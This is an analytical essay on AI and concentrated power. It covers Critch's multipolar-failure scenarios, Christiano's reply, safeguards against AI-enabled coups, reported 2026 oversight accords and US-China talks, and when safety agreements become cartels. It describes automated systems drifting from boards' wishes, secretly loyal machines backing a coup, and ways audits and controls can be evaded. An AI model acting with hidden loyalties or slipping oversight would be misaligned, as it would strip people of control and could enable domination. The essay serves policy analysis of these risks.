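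Ordinary people can restrain the other groups only if they have something to withhold, and automation may make withholding their labour less effective. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) suggests they could withhold information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so a competitive market pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever can best exploit it. Journalists, researchers and artists could instead form organisations to negotiate with AI companies over payment and permitted uses. These organisations would need a way to stop companies from copying the work without an agreement, and protection from competition law, which might treat them as a cartel. Their bargaining power would also shrink if AI companies could train good models without new human work.

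### Obedient systems and lost control

Several powers can check each other and still be unable to stop a process none of them wants. Andrew Critch argues this through several versions of the same story in his post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

Companies buy software that manages staff and makes business decisions. Those that automate the most can negotiate and deliver faster, so the others have to follow. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other and need less and less from anyone else. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so courts that judge monopolies by the harm to consumers find no grounds to act. The boards can no longer tell whether their companies serve them. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies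 eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people, unlike machines, need.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with loose rules attract the fastest-growing companies. All the versions end the same way, because competition continues no matter who carries out each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep walking and that person catches up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than stopping one member. By analogy, making one company's AI safer would change little, and people would have to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies.

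Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked why shareholders would lose out if the machines served them. He argued that an obedient company would automate just as fully and trade just as quickly, but its proceeds would go to its owners and be used as they wished. If oxygen ran short, the company's AI would secure a supply, much as it would secure electricity for its factories. He concluded that the story depends on misaligned AI.

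Critch replied that boards would tell their automated chief executives to stop consulting them, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but a company that kept them while its competitors didn't would be at a disadvantage. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard case of misalignment, the kind of failure alignment research should prevent.

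A lot depends on how much supervision slows a company's growth. If two companies start at the same size, and the supervised one grows 15% a year while the unsupervised one grows 20%, the unsupervised one will be 2.3 times as large after 20 years. If supervision reduces growth only from 20% to 19.9%, the difference after 20 years is less than 2%, and shareholders would have little reason to give up supervision. Christiano expected preserving human values to require very little sacrifice. That seems right if agents can summarise their decisions honestly for people, but less so if people have to check thousands of fast decisions themselves.

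Another participant in the discussion argued that a handful of governments have enough legal authority and physical force to make companies slow down, and would want to if their own obedient agents warned them of the danger. Critch was less hopeful. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more competing cultures would loosen their control over AI until humanity died out this century. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

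Christiano's objection is strong against the claim that perfectly obedient agents would let their owners die. It is less reassuring for people who own nothing, because a company can serve its shareholders faithfully while everyone else loses their income and influence. Critch's story could therefore come partly true without any agent disobeying.

### Safeguards that leave rivals in place

One proposal for limiting domination without merging the rivals is to share access to the best systems. Forethought recommends that a company's board, its auditors, regulators, legislators from several parties and trusted foreign governments get the same access as its executives and the head of state. If sharing a capability is too dangerous, these people should at least see records of how others use it.

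Hadshar and Davidson add that a government could require the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. At the growth rates given earlier (4.5-fold a year for computing power and threefold for algorithms), effective compute grows tenfold in about ten and a half months, so the rule would limit the leader's advantage without removing it. The rule could fail if the leader concealed its best model, or if the buyers had too few chips to run many copies. It would also make theft and misuse more likely, so a sensible version would share tools for analysis and strategy widely, but tools for hacking or weapons with only a few.

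A government can protect itself by buying agents from several providers. Suppose an army has three equal suppliers, each with an independent 10% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. The chance that at least one has done this is 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier, but the chance that all three have is only 0.1%. If one supplier's machines attempted a coup and the other two-thirds would resist, using three suppliers is safer. It may be more dangerous if the others would do nothing, since Davidson thinks a coup could need only a tenth of the machines to be secretly loyal to its leader. Buying from several providers also achieves little if they all adapted the same underlying model, or if the danger comes from the head of state who commands all the machines.

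Agents that put the law before their operator's orders would help against such a leader. Forethought also wants a ministry's agents to serve the ministry's official purpose, not a politician's private interests, and a company's agents to refuse to help executives escape their board's supervision. Somebody still has to interpret the rules in unclear cases. If agents follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers gain power through intentions that nobody else can see. If agents defer to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If they interpret the rules themselves, someone may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing models and rules on a huge number of unusual cases, including absurd ones, to find principles that rarely fail badly. Even a well-tested agent would be a weak safeguard if a ruler could retrain it or change the law.

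Developers could therefore require several people to approve dangerous actions, such as training a model without its usual restrictions, and more people to approve projects that use a lot of compute. If each of three independent approvers has a 20% chance of going along with an abuse, the chance that all three do is 0.8%. But they are hardly independent if one executive can dismiss all three. Busy approvers may also sign requests without checking them, and the requirement could delay a necessary response in an emergency.

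Audits can check whether the other safeguards work. Auditors need records of how people use the model, and to find a hidden loyalty they also need deep access and capable AI tools. They may miss a problem if the company chooses and pays them, or if it changes the model after they leave. Forethought therefore wants testers to attack the whole arrangement, looking for ways around the rules and monitoring as well as faults in the model.

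All these measures restrict the people most able to refuse them. They are probably easier to introduce while leading companies still depend on customers, employees and courts than after agents have replaced most of that support.

### What rival controllers have agreed

The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower development of the most advanced AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic also committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

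Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

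CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that January date, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance. They also agreed to announce by the end of December how they will monitor their models' alignment, so that the models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

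These controls address agents that disobey, but they would do much less to stop a company or president from misusing agents that obey, which is the main danger in the argument about coups. A company that hires its own auditor can also choose a lenient one, unless someone else sets the auditor's duties and reads the results.

The United States and China have also begun to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the first meeting would be held by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the aims included exchanging methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement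 in control and creating a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences. In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted him as saying that this work had begun.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in China that month, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump meanwhile said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

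| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | If someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges on outside evaluators | Promises by individual companies | Criticism, and perhaps lost trust |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with dates | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue | Diplomatic | The other side can protest or stop talking |
| Human control of military AI | Spoken understanding | No published text to appeal to |
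| US controls on chip exports | Law, imposed by one side | The government can penalise the seller |
| European Union's AI Act | Law | Regulators can impose fines |

Neither of the two enforceable items was an agreement between rival controllers, and neither is mainly meant to address concentrated power. Export controls preserve an American lead. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that the European law classifies systems by how people use them rather than by capability, which leaves control over the underlying technology comparatively unexamined.

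The promises may still be useful. In the repeated race, two companies could stay safe without a court to enforce their promises if each expected the other to stay safe, and evaluators who report publicly could support that expectation. An incident channel could keep rivals from mistaking an accident for an attack. The racing model also gives rivals a reason to be selective about what they share. Exchanging test methods helps everyone take precautions, while news that a rival is only weeks behind may persuade the leader to drop its precautions. But a government can't verify that a rival has slowed down without learning something about its progress, so some of this risk is unavoidable.

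### When does a safety agreement become a cartel?

Companies that agree to slow down also reduce competition. Suppose that a joint delay lowers the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, and that the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm to the public. The delay is then worth 20 units to the public. If customers lose 15 units through higher prices and later products, the public still gains 5. If the companies continue the delay after finishing the safety work, customers keep losing and get nothing in return, and the agreement becomes collusion in the sense used here, even if its terms haven't changed.

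The companies are poorly placed to judge when that happens, because they may profit from the delay in either case. An outside body would need to see the evidence of danger, limit the agreement to the activities that cause the danger, and set a date on which the agreement ends unless the body renews it. The agreement would exclude terms on prices, customers or wages, and any joint refusal to sell to companies that had not signed.

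Safety standards can also keep competitors out. The companies that signed the White House accord could easily afford a $50 million audit, but the cost could stop a small developer from entering the market. If the White House makes the accord binding, it could reduce this problem by basing the requirements on what a model can do, so that a harmless model does not need the same audit as one that can hack into a bank.

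Companies may avoid a useful safety agreement because they fear prosecution under competition law. Vincent and colleagues want governments to create "safe harbours", rules that state which joint actions by information producers are legal. Governments could create similar rules for joint safety work, but an exemption would deserve more suspicion if the companies involved were already the strongest in the market.

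No competition authority has power over the United States and China. If they agreed to keep the most capable agents out of everyone else's hands, they might prevent much misuse by small actors but also make their own dominance permanent. Other countries would have to judge the agreement without inspecting either side's models, and could do little more than build their own or buy access on the terms the two offered.
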